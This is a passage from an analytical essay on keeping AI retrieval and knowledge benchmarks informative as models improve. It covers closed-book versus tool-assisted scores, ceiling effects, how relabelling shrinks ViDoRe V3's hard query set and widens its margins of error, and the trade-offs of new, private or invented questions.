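Later scores are much higher, but some come from models that used tools, so those scores aren't closed-book results. A June table in R&D World (2026) gives scores with and without tools for four models.

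| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |

*LiveBrowseComp* reports a similar closed-book figure for Seed 2.0, which answered 50.2% of the exam's questions in at least one of four attempts. Tools added only 8.0 points.

Without tools, the best score rose from 8.0% to at least 59.0% in about 17 months. This rise is too fast to be a good guide to ViDoRe V3, because many of the exam's questions are mathematics or science problems that a model can solve by reasoning better, without knowing more facts. A model can't work out Citigroup's margin for 2024 by reasoning unless it remembers the figures behind it. The hard queries about annual reports should stay hard for longer than the exam's questions did, unless models train on the benchmark itself.

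### The ceiling effect

When Humanity's Last Exam came out, it was so hard that it barely separated the models. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, and Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. A benchmark that has become too easy also barely separates models, which is called the ceiling effect. If one system makes half as many mistakes as another, they might score 80% and 60% on one test, but 98% and 96% on an easier one. On the 215 computer science queries in ViDoRe V3, that two-point gap would be about four queries.

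BrowseComp is approaching this state for agents that can search. R&D World lists scores of 84.4% for GPT-5.5, 87.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5. The two Claude models differ by about one question out of 1,266.

Relabelling removes the queries that newer models can answer without documents. This keeps scores on the hard subset from approaching the maximum, but it leaves fewer queries. If a new panel answered 30% of the roughly 1,244 hard queries in ViDoRe V3, about 871 would remain, and the 95% margin of error for a score of 50% would grow from 2.8 points to 3.3. The table continues the example, with each new panel answering 30% of the remaining queries. The last column gives the smallest gap between two systems' scores that could be distinguished from chance, assuming that exactly one of the two is right on a fifth of the queries.

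| New panels so far | Hard queries left | Margin of error at 50% | Gap needed between two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,244 | 2.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 871 | 3.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 610 | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 427 | 4.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 4 | 299 | 5.7 points | 5.1 points |

One relabelling does little harm, but four would double the margin of error. Faulty queries would also make up a growing share of the hard set. If 37 of the 1,244 hard queries (3%) were faulty and no panel ever matched their reference answers, they would make up 12% of the 299 hard queries left after four relabellings. Domains where most queries are already easy would run out of hard ones first. Computer science starts with only about 29, so a 30% loss would leave about 20.

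### Renewing the labels or the questions

The response that takes the least work is to rerun the panel on a schedule, perhaps once a year. A builder who keeps the existing easy labels only has to retest the hard queries. With six new models, that means about 7,500 short answers, all of which a judge has to grade. If the judge accepted 1% of wrong answers and the models never abstained, a rerun could mislabel about 73 hard queries as easy, so people should check a sample of the queries whose labels change.

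Scores from before and after a relabelling are not directly comparable. Suppose a system has answered 678 of the 1,244 hard queries correctly, or 54.5%. A new panel then leads to 373 of those queries being relabelled easy, including 261 that the system had right. It has 417 of the remaining 871 right, so its score falls to 47.9% although the system has not changed. The builder can prevent confusion by dating each set of labels and publishing every system's result on every query. Anyone can then rescore an old system on the new hard subset without rerunning it, which helps because its model may no longer be available.

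Writing questions about new facts takes far more work. For the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp*, the 30-minute solving test alone took about 500 hours, since three people failed to solve each question in that time. This excludes the writing, the other checks and all the rejected questions. Renewal takes less work in some subjects, such as programming, where LiveCodeBench collects new problems from competitions.

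New questions also make it harder to compare scores over time. If agents score 40% on one edition and 45% on the next, the agents may have improved or the questions may be easier. Running the same systems on both editions helps, as long as those systems haven't learned the newer facts. Human solve rates help too, but they are imprecise. Even if people had attempted all 335 questions, the margin of error on their 31% solve rate would be about five points.

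Private queries allow the cleanest comparison over time, because the questions can stay the same for years. Loison and colleagues hold back two collections, and Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions to check for models that do well only on the public ones. Private queries still need new closed-book tests, because newer models may know more about the subject or have read the source documents elsewhere. Outsiders can't check private questions for errors, and anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the questions to the company that runs it.

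A benchmark builder can also invent the documents, as *RECON* does with its case files, so that no model knows the facts at first. Later models may train on the documents once they are public, but a program can easily produce a new set. Scores from different sets are comparable only if the sets are equally difficult, which is hard to guarantee. When SeedRG replaced the entities in HotpotQA questions, GPT-5's accuracy when given the correct documents fell by about half.

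For ViDoRe V3, rerunning the panel makes the most sense, because invented reports would no longer test systems on real ones. A builder can check at any time whether a rerun is due by asking one strong new model for short answers to the 1,244 hard queries, without documents. If it gets 2% of them right, the labels still fit that model well, but at 20% or 30% it is time to run a new panel.
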